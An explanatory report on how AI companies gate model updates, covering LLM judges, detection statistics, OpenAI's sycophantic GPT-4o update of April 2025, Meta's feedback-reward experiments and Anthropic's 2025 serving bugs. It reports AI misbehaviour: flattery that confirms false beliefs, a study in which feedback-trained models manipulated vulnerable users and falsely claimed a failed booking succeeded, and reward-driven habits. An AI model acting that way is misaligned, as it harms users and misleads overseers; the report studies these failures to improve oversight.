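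Signals from users miss some harms, and more traffic won't fix this. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing service Pinterest measures harmful posts. Some users don't report harmful content because they went looking for it, and across Pinterest's policies, reports correlate only weakly with how much harmful content people see. A chat user has just as little reason to press thumbs-down when the assistant confirms their false belief. The problem gets worse if the company also uses thumbs ratings as a training reward, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update, because training has then already pushed up the number the gate relies on.

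Side-by-side preference tests remove one difficulty because both answers respond to the same request. In August 2024 an updated GPT-4o retook first place in Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between answers without knowing which model wrote them. The Decoder cautioned that such rankings have limited validity and can vary a lot with the task. People can judge tone and clarity quickly, but few will check citations before voting.

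#### Fixed test prompts

Asking a model prepared questions is the fastest direct way to check whether its answers are right, but the meaning of the score depends on the questions. A model that calls every number prime scores 100% on a set of only primes and 50% on a set split evenly between primes and composites.

An average score can also hide changes in which questions a model gets wrong. GPT-4's score on the medical questions fell by only 4.2 percentage points, yet 12.2% of its answers changed. A gate can detect this by comparing the two versions answer by answer. It also has to run the old version twice to measure how often its answers differ between runs.

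In a talk in October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor named three weaknesses of such tests. The score may depend on the wording of the prompt, the test may not measure the quality it claims to measure, and the questions may have been in the model's training data. A company can reduce the last risk by writing new questions or replaying past conversations, but open-ended answers then need a person or an automated grader to score them.

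### How a judge's mistakes hide a rare harm

A model judge can read far more answers than people can. Dobi and colleagues report about 100 times the throughput of human reviewers at Pinterest, with results in under 24 hours. A gate can therefore use a model judge to count instances of a specific behaviour, such as encouraging a user's false belief.

Two numbers describe the judge's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it leaves alone. Together they determine what the gate sees:

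measured rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and an update triples the rate of a harmful behaviour from 0.1% to 0.3%. Before the update, the judge correctly flags 0.09% of all answers and wrongly flags 0.999%, for a measured rate of 1.09%. After the update, the measured rate is 1.27%, an increase of only about a sixth.

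Specificity matters most here because nearly all the answers are harmless, so even a low false alarm rate produces more false alarms than there are real cases. The next table shows how many answers a gate needs from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the tripling, again at a 5% error rate.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Measured rate before | Measured rate after | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
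| 100% | 100% | 0.10% | 0.30% | 7,800 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.19% | 0.37% | 13,500 |
| 100% | 99% | 1.10% | 1.30% | 47,400 |
| 90% | 99% | 1.09% | 1.27% | 57,700 |

A canary with 10,000 answers a day would need to run for less than a day with a perfect judge and almost six days with the judge in the last row. Perfect sensitivity would shorten the longer run by only about a day, because false alarms cause most of the delay. For the same reason, Pinterest tunes its labelling prompts to reduce false alarms first, while requiring the model to keep catching enough of the real cases.

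These figures assume that the judge has the same error rates on both versions. Suppose the new version writes more cautiously, and the judge's specificity on its answers is 99.2% instead of 99%. The measured rate after the update would then be 1.07%, slightly lower than before, even though the harm has tripled.

### How reliable judges are in 2026

Current model judges do well on tasks with clear criteria. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) compared GPT-5.6 Sol with three graduate annotators, who used the same three-way scheme to grade answers from four leading models. Its labels matched the human labels on 90% to 93% of answers and produced the same ranking of the four models.

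Agreement is weaker on matters of preference. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models of April 2026, using Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On human preferences between chat answers, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 85% of the time but had a κ of only 0.51. The same agreement on an evenly balanced two-way choice would give a κ of 0.70, so the low κ is probably due partly to ties, which the 85% leaves out. On questions with objectively correct answers, κ ranged from 0.27 to 0.88 depending on the judge. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on the preference test and twentieth on the objective one, so a company can't choose a judge from a general ranking.

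Norman and colleagues also found that repeatable verdicts can still be biased. Two judges gave nearly the same verdicts every time but strongly favoured an answer because of its position in the pair. None of the 21 judges showed more than a tiny preference for longer answers, however, so that older worry has largely gone.

When harmful answers are rare, high agreement with human labels is weak evidence that a judge can detect them. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) checked a judge on 105 responses from recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. On one criterion, whether a response gave a faithful description, the judge marked every response as faithful. It agreed with the human labels on 102 responses (97%) but missed all three inaccurate ones, so its κ was zero. Three cases are too few to estimate the judge's sensitivity.

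Judges also differ in the direction of their errors. *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect human rights, compared four judges with human labels. Grok, Gemini and the Qatari model Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, while ChatGPT did the opposite. Fanar's safety filter also refused to grade some cases, disproportionately harmful ones, so a gate that drops ungraded answers would undercount harmful ones.

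Human labels have limits too. When *SciIntBench* (2026) had people check 1,000 responses to requests involving research misconduct, they agreed least with each other and with the automated judges on covert requests. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) found that a judge comparing research reports matched individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts matched each other 58% of the time. That result is based on 50 human judgments of ten pairs of reports. On such open-ended questions, human labels don't give a gate a firm standard for checking its judge.

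### Correcting the count with human labels

Where people do agree on the right label, a company can measure the judge's errors and undo their average effect. It takes a sample of answers, has people label them, runs the judge on the same sample, and estimates sensitivity and specificity. Rearranging the formula for the measured rate then gives

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

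With the numbers above, a measured rate of 1.27% becomes (0.0127 − 0.01) / 0.89, or 0.3%. The gate can instead convert its limit, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. If the company tolerates harmful behaviour in at most 0.2% of answers, the limit on the share of answers this judge flags becomes 1.18%.

The human-labelled sample limits how accurate the correction can be. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) derives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. Suppose people have labelled 1,000 harmless answers and the judge wrongly flagged ten of them. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, the corrected estimate of 0.3% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero to 1%.

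With the judge, a margin of 0.1 points would take about 49,000 human labels, while having people label a random sample of answers without it would take about 11,500. If the judge's specificity were 99.9%, using it would take only about 6,000. Lee and colleagues similarly found in real data that none of the seven judges they examined beat direct human labelling for a fixed number of labels when judging human preferences in Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

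The judge's false alarms are less of a problem for a gate than for someone who needs the absolute rate, because a gate compares two versions. If the judge makes the same errors on both, the false alarms largely cancel out. Dividing the measured difference of 0.178 points by 0.89 then gives the true difference of 0.2, even if the specificity isn't known precisely.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can fail when a judge's errors differ between the models it grades. Fiedler summarises a judge by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is the divisor in the correction and equals 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.53 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 when grading answers from Gemma 3. In that subject, using one model's calibration to correct both models' results produced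 a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. Lee and colleagues' method assumes that the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is right, which was not true in Fiedler's data.

Two versions of one assistant usually differ less than models from two companies, so the distortion should be smaller in most rollouts. But an update that changes the assistant's style might also change the judge's errors, and the company can't know without human labels for the new version's answers. People can start labelling answers to prepared prompts before the rollout, but they have to label answers to real users while the canary runs.

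People can instead review only some of the answers. When an alert fires at Pinterest, the system grades the same sample again and sends experts the flagged items that most influenced the result before anyone accepts the change as real. A gate could have people check every answer that the judge flags in both groups, without telling them which version wrote it. If they make no mistakes, this removes the false alarms, and about 8,700 answers per group are enough to detect the tripling from 0.1% to 0.3%. The judge would flag roughly 205 answers across both groups, which a small team could read in a day. This check would still miss harmful answers that the judge doesn't flag, and if an update makes harmful answers harder for the judge to detect, the confirmed rate can fall while the true rate rises.

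## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Four days later, the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI first explained the problem briefly in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A longer explanation, dated 2 May, describes how the update got through a review that included offline evaluations, expert testers and an A/B test.

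### How the update got through review

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. For each update, the company tests many small changes to the training separately and then combines them in one model. The training includes reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether a response is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

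The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (details carried over from earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

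The combined model did well in offline evaluations, including most of those that tested behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

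Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, no tester explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company had to weigh the testers' unease against good metrics, and it launched the update because the users who had tried the model responded well. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, and its account is less favourable to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's summary, a candidate known inside the company as "HH" won the A/B tests because users returned more often, but the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found it too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. The two accounts differ on whether anyone identified the sycophancy before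 launch. If the team did, OpenAI could have counted sycophantic answers in both test groups, which takes hours on a service of that size, whereas an automated gate cannot measure a general sense that something is off.

### Full exposure came before the evidence

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began the general rollout |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the rollout |
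| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Monitored early usage, internal signals and user feedback |
| Late on Sunday 27 April | Changed the system prompt to reduce the sycophancy |
| Monday 28 April | Began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours |

The rollout reached everyone by Friday, but OpenAI did not conclude that the model was misbehaving until Sunday. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Even if each visited on only one day a week, ChatGPT would average about 70 million users a day.

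A slower rollout would have limited the damage. If OpenAI had held the update at 5% of users over the weekend, about 25 million weekly users would have received it, plenty for complaints to surface, while the other 475 million kept the old version. But a soak period helps only if someone looks at the right evidence during it. A gate that waited three days and then checked the approval figures would probably have advanced the update anyway.

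OpenAI changed the system prompt first because that was the fastest remedy. It was also a weaker one, since OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's output less than further training does.

Warning signs appeared before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that in March, OpenAI's leaders received many puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Some of the tendency may therefore have already been present in the older version, and a comparison with a control group would have missed that part.

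### Why a larger A/B test would not have helped

More data reduces sampling noise (the random variation in a limited sample) but not bias (a consistent gap between what the metric measures and what the company cares about).

Here is an invented example. An update makes an assistant more agreeable. In routine conversations, which make up 95% of the total, users' approval rises by 1 point and their welfare stays the same. In the other 5%, people ask for personal advice. They enjoy hearing that they are right, so approval rises by 3 points, but the advice is bad and their welfare falls by 20. The averages are

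approval: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 3 = +1.1

welfare: 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × (−20) = −1.0

Suppose approval scores vary between conversations with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the gate advances the update once the data rule out a fall in approval. The table shows a typical result at three sample sizes.

| Conversations per version | 95% confidence interval for the change in approval | Gate's decision | True change in welfare |
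|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.65 to +2.85 | Hold | −1.0 |
| 10,000 | +0.55 to +1.65 | Advance | −1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | +1.04 to +1.16 | Advance | −1.0 |

The gate makes the right decision only in the first row, where the sample is too small for a confident result. Larger samples give stronger evidence that approval is higher, which is true, but welfare is lower. The statistical methods that Netflix and Spotify developed control sampling noise, so none of them would have fixed this problem.

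Splitting the results by topic doesn't help either if the gate still measures approval, because the update then appears to do best in the personal-advice conversations. The company has to measure something else in those conversations. If reviewers could score welfare directly, and their scores also had a standard deviation of 20, they would need to read only about 17 advice conversations from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the fall in welfare. If one conversation in twenty is about personal advice, the company would need to draw about 340 conversations at random from each version to find that many.

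A reviewer often can't tell from one conversation whether the advice did harm, since someone who quits a job on an assistant's encouragement may regret it only months later. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had made this kind of mistake by focusing too much on short-term feedback and not fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. According to its later account, far more people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year earlier, so approval was a poor guide in a larger share of conversations. OpenAI added that this use had not been a primary focus.

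### The same signal as reward and release check

The second failure was that OpenAI used thumbs ratings both to train the update and to decide whether to release it, so the release check was not independent of the training. This would matter even if user approval were a fairly good measure of quality.

User ratings are some evidence of answer quality when the company uses them only as a release check, because some users notice when answers become less accurate. Once the company also trains the model on them, high ratings mostly show that training raised the ratings, whether by making answers better or more flattering.

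Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training of this kind makes a model more agreeable. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgments. Let *p* be the share of answers in which the model endorses the user's belief before this training. Let *g* be the average reward for those answers minus the average reward for the others. If β is the strength of the training and is small, the change in *p* is approximately

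β · p · (1 − p) · g

The sign of *g* therefore determines the direction of the change. If a model endorses users' mistaken beliefs 30% of the time, and agreement receives 0.2 more reward, training with β = 1 raises the share to about 34%. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derived a penalty for agreement that stops the increase while changing the trained model as little as possible.

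Under the formula, changes that looked beneficial separately could do harm together. Suppose the existing rewards put *g* at −0.10, so that training discourages agreement, and each of three changes raises *g* by 0.04. With any two of them, *g* is still −0.02, but with all three it is +0.02 and training starts to encourage agreement. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

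Thumbs ratings were only one of the rewards, and the A/B test also measured usage patterns and which of two answers people preferred. These extra measures may have added less independent evidence than they appeared to. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, analysed first-day behaviour on Meta's assistant. A thumbs-up ratio 10 percentage points higher went with 5% higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week, and for heart-emoji reactions the odds were 8% higher. If people tend to return to an assistant that pleases them, a model that is more pleasing but no better can raise both ratings and return visits.

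### Experiments on training with user feedback

Han and colleagues at Meta also ran the most direct public test of one signal in both roles. Users of Meta's assistant can mark a reply with a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about one message in a thousand. The team trained a model to predict these reactions. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, the model's average score on 10,000 fixed prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live A/B tests. The team therefore proposed using the score as a release gate, alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety.

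They then trained two versions of the model with the same predictor as a reward, weighted differently in each, and compared them with an otherwise identical model trained without that reward. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | No Love reward | Moderate weight | Aggressive weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions in the live test | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score offline | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
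| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye in consecutive replies, because users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation and the predictor had learned that pattern. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and scored lower on safety. Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where an approval score is least likely to track a user's welfare.

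A gate that measured only Love reactions would have chosen the aggressive version and correctly predicted that reactions would rise. The predictor was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, so a high score did not show that an answer was accurate. Per 100,000 messages, the aggressive version earned about 28 extra Love reactions but produced about 2,080 extra messages containing "bye", so anyone counting farewells would have seen the problem quickly.

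An earlier experiment suggests that the harm can be much better hidden. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small open models on thumbs ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the simulated users described a harmful urge, such as returning to drugs, and some gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such answers, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

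On two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, this model scored no worse than before the training. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved test scores but barely reduced the harm. In another setting, the chatbot learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out conversations that a model judge considered harmful, the chatbot stopped lying but began talking users out of booking.

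The experiment used simulated users and models far weaker than today's, so it can't show how often this happens in a real service. It does show that adding a sycophancy test, the remedy OpenAI chose after April, has limits. Such a test would probably have caught the GPT-4o update, whose flattery was obvious enough for OpenAI to recognise within days, but it could miss a model that flatters only a few vulnerable people.

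There is also evidence against blaming user feedback for sycophancy in general. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three families of open models at successive stages of training. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, its sycophancy score was already at least 92% of its score after training on human preferences. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it or left it unchanged in the other five.

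These models had at most eight billion parameters, and their preference data did not come from the thumbs ratings of a live service. The results therefore don't contradict OpenAI's explanation of what changed between two versions of GPT-4o. But they mean that a company should test for sycophancy after any further training, including updates that don't change the feedback reward.

### Sycophancy measurements after the rollback

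Researchers told Fortune (2025) in the week of the rollback that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and published results with GPT-5 that August. On prepared conversations that resemble real traffic, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, where lower is better. The fast version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early A/B tests, OpenAI randomly sampled the fast version's live answers and found that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

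The offline score had fallen by a similar 64%, which is reassuring because a model that had only learned to handle the prepared prompts would have improved less on real traffic. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, so the offline test is again not an independent check. If the grader misses a subtle form of flattery, training won't remove it and the offline test won't detect it. The live test has the same weakness if it used the same grader, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did. OpenAI also reported only relative changes, so the remaining rate could be 3% of answers or 0.03%.

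OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) extended the work to people in distress. With advice from more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. It compared that version with the August one on new test sets, including one for emotional reliance. Later cards need careful reading as evidence about live behaviour. OpenAI built the main safety benchmarks in the GPT-5.1 card from cases that its models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The results in the GPT-5.5 card of April 2026 come from offline evaluations unless OpenAI notes otherwise.

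xAI's Grok 4.1 beat its predecessor in live testing but scored higher than Grok 4 on a sycophancy test. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) describes a two-week rollout to a growing share of traffic, with continuous blind comparisons in which users preferred the new model to its predecessor 64.78% of the time. The *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives a sycophancy rate of 0.07 for Grok 4, 0.19 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 0.23 without it. Each test prompt combines a factual question with a wrong guess from the user, so the test measures whether the model gives in on facts but does not cover flattery or emotional validation.

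xAI doesn't connect the two results, and they don't prove that users preferred Grok 4.1 because it was more compliant. The new model may have won on style while getting worse at resisting wrong suggestions for some other reason. But xAI had the measurement that OpenAI had lacked in April, and it released the model with a rate about three times as high. A sycophancy score protects users only if the company decides beforehand how bad a score will stop the release.

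### Goblins: a side effect with no test

A test for sycophancy can't catch other unexpected habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one that was mostly harmless. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few odd creature metaphors asked the team to include them. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The habit continued because these increases didn't look alarming, and no evaluation score had dropped or training metric jumped.

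The habit of mentioning goblins grew stronger with GPT-5.4 a few months later, and this time OpenAI traced it to "Nerdy", an optional playful personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The reward meant to encourage this personality also favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, it scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem.

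OpenAI had applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. Some of the model's own answers then became examples for further training, which reinforced the pattern. OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. Employees noticed the references to goblins as soon as they tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

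As in April 2025, a reward encouraged something its designers had not intended, though this case was milder. A gate that tested the Nerdy personality only among people who had chosen it would have missed the spread to everyone else. Nobody counted the words until users and employees had noticed the change.

### Should testers' impressions stop a launch?

After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI committed to blocking launches because of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B test results are good. It also said it would formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to stop a release, and would sometimes add an early "alpha" test for volunteers. Only the testers had given any warning during the April review, and Willison thought the biggest mistake had been letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule them.

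However, a single case is weak support for a general veto. People study the April update because the testers turned out to be right. If OpenAI had earlier overruled testers whose worries proved unfounded, nobody would have written a postmortem, and neither of OpenAI's accounts reports how often past misgivings proved correct. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, points out that odd models are common during development, their faults are very hard to pin down, and relying on qualitative judgments "feels risky". Han and colleagues similarly found that reading Meta's answers by hand did not scale and missed subtler changes.

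An invented example shows how a tester veto could block sound updates. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers object to 70% of the faulty updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 100 updates, they will object to seven faulty ones and 18 sound ones. If every objection cancels a release, 18 of the 25 cancellations will stop a sound update, and three faulty updates will still be released. If an objection only delays the release for a few days while someone investigates, the company will have 25 short delays and a good chance of catching seven serious faults.

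The alternative is to release, watch closely and reverse quickly. OpenAI makes part of this case in its account of the update, arguing that evaluations can't predict everything and that for subtle changes in tone or style, "real-world use helps us spot problems". In April, OpenAI made its first correction less than four days after the rollout began. That speed may well be good enough for a change in tone that is merely irritating, and this approach avoids stopping good updates on a hunch.

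But a rollback does not undo what people did on the new model's advice. It also depends on users noticing the fault. They noticed the exaggerated flattery within days, but the goblins persisted for months, and a person whose false belief the assistant has confirmed may never complain. Quick reversal is therefore a weaker safeguard for personal advice than for style, and the April update changed both.

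A hold also makes testers' impressions easier to audit. Testers can compare answers without knowing which version wrote them, and record their objections before they see the A/B results. Someone then has to turn "slightly off" into a countable behaviour, such as how often the model praises a bad plan. Conversation replay, a later remedy, makes it possible to count this before any user has the new version. OpenAI's commitment does not specify who may call such a hold or what evidence would be enough to lift it.

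## Three serving faults at Anthropic, August and September 2025

In August and September 2025, some of Claude's users got worse answers, although Anthropic had not changed the model. OpenAI's April update, by contrast, had changed GPT-4o for every user. Anthropic traced the complaints to three bugs in its serving system, the hardware and software that run a trained model and deliver its answers. The bugs had overlapping effects, and Anthropic's report gives two start dates for one of them, the sampling fault.

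| Fault | Models | Began | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | New routing logic from 4 September |
| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 25 August | Rollback on 2 September |
| Sampling | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | 25 or 26 August | Rollbacks from 4 September |

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own service or the cloud platforms Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic aims for the same quality everywhere, so it has to check every change to this system on several combinations of hardware and software.

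### Short requests on long-context servers

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Anthropic was preparing to offer Sonnet 4 with a window of one million tokens (words or pieces of words) and had set up some servers for it. From 5 August, a routing error sent some shorter requests to those servers, which made the answers worse. Anthropic doesn't explain why the servers' configuration had this effect.

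The error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers. The change unintentionally sent more short requests to the long-context servers. The share of affected requests reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. It peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Some had many, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that follow-up requests tend to go to the same server as the earlier request.

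Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each and the router misdirects 0.8% of them, or 400 requests. If it picks these requests independently, about 330 users get at least one bad answer, and most of them get only one. If routing is completely sticky, eight users get all 400 bad answers and the other 992 get none. The average quality is the same in both cases, but with sticky routing the product is badly degraded for those eight users.

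### Corrupted probabilities

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own service. A speed optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear in that context. The answer to an English question might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and some generated code contained obvious syntax errors. The fault affected the two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

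A program can detect part of this fault without understanding the answer, by counting Thai or Chinese characters in replies to English prompts. But the check has to run on the affected hardware, as was also true for ChatGPT's gibberish in February 2024.

### How the sampler lost the likeliest token

To write each token, Claude gives every possible next token a probability. The sampling code ranks the tokens and keeps the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. It picks one of these at random. Claude is too large for one chip, so on TPUs the code has to gather and sort probabilities from several chips.

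In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most likely token at a temperature of zero, when the model should always choose that token. The model computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which turns the code into chip instructions, converted some steps to 32-bit. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4004 and 0.4010. In the 16-bit format, both round to about 0.4004 and tie, while the 32-bit format keeps them distinct. Two steps that should pick the same token as most likely can then pick different ones, and the most likely token is dropped. Anthropic added a workaround for the zero-temperature case.

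In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the sampling code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which it believed was no longer needed. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug in approximate top-k, an operation that quickly finds the most likely tokens. The operation saves time by allowing errors among the least likely ones, which should be harmless. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), however, it returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

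The loss matters most when one token is far more likely than the rest. If the right token has a probability of 95% and the sampler drops it, the sampler chooses among tokens that share the other 5%, so a token that should appear 1% of the time appears 20% of the time.

The bug was also hard to reproduce. Its behaviour depended on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and later rolled back the code for Opus 3, after users reported problems consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there too as a precaution.

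### Why the usual checks found nothing

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics. Engineers also spot-check changes, which go to a canary first. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic began investigating only late in the month, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If a wrong token breaks a line of code, the model may repair it a few lines later, and a benchmark that checks only whether the finished program runs will count a success, even though the user gets a slower and stranger answer. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary a good deal by chance.

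Each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, so users' reports were inconsistent and the problem looked like random variation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside engineers commented on the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms.

Anthropic had not thought of the load-balancing change as a risk to quality. Complaints jumped on 29 August, the day of the change, but Anthropic did not immediately connect the two because the change was otherwise routine. From 5 August onwards, the routing error could also have affected both the canary and the control group of any later release, in which case comparing them would not have revealed it.

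Anthropic's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company announced on 9 September that it had fixed two faults, in Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5. It added Opus 3 to the affected models on 12 September and published its full report on the 17th. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, noted that the company had previously reported serving bugs that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

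### How an average dilutes a fault

Even a serious fault barely changes the average pass rate if it affects few answers. Suppose normal answers pass a quality check 80% of the time and affected ones 60%. The 20-point drop is an assumption, since Anthropic has published no such figure. If the fault affects a share *s* of answers, the average pass rate falls by 20*s* points.

The number of answers that a gate needs from each group, for an 80% chance of detecting the fall at a two-sided error rate of 5%, is

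n = 7.85 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the average pass rates without and with the fault.

| Share of answers affected | Fall in the average | Answers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% (peak on Bedrock) | 0.036 points | 19.4 million |
| 0.8% (Sonnet 4 at first) | 0.16 points | 984,000 |
| 16% (Sonnet 4 in the worst hour) | 3.2 points | 2,590 |
| 100% (affected answers only) | 20 points | 79 |

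The number of answers needed to detect the fault is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the difference it makes to the pass rate. When the share of affected requests rose from 0.8% to 16%, a factor of 20, the number needed fell by a factor of about 380. A benchmark of 1,000 questions has no realistic chance of detecting the fault at the 0.8% share. If each answer passes or fails independently, two runs on a healthy system differ by about 1.4 points on average, nearly nine times the effect of the fault at that share.

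Faults are harder to detect when Claude corrects most of its own mistakes. If affected answers then pass only 5 percentage points less often, a gate needs nearly 16 million answers per group to detect a fault that affects 0.8% of answers.

### Restoring the signal by splitting the results

The last row of the table suggests a remedy. Affected answers are easy to tell from normal ones once the two are separated, so a gate can split its results, for example by server type, user or platform, and test each slice on its own.

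For the routing fault, it is useful to group requests by server type. A company could compare 79 short requests that went to long-context servers with 79 that went to normal ones, and grade 158 answers instead of nearly two million. It would have to search the records of about 9,900 requests to find the 79 misrouted ones, but a program can do that without grading any answers. Both samples should contain similar requests, because those with long documents may be harder to answer on either type of server.

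To limit false stops, testing 20 slices with the Bonferroni correction raises the requirement from 79 to about 150 answers per group. Averaging all the slices together reduces sensitivity much more than this correction does.

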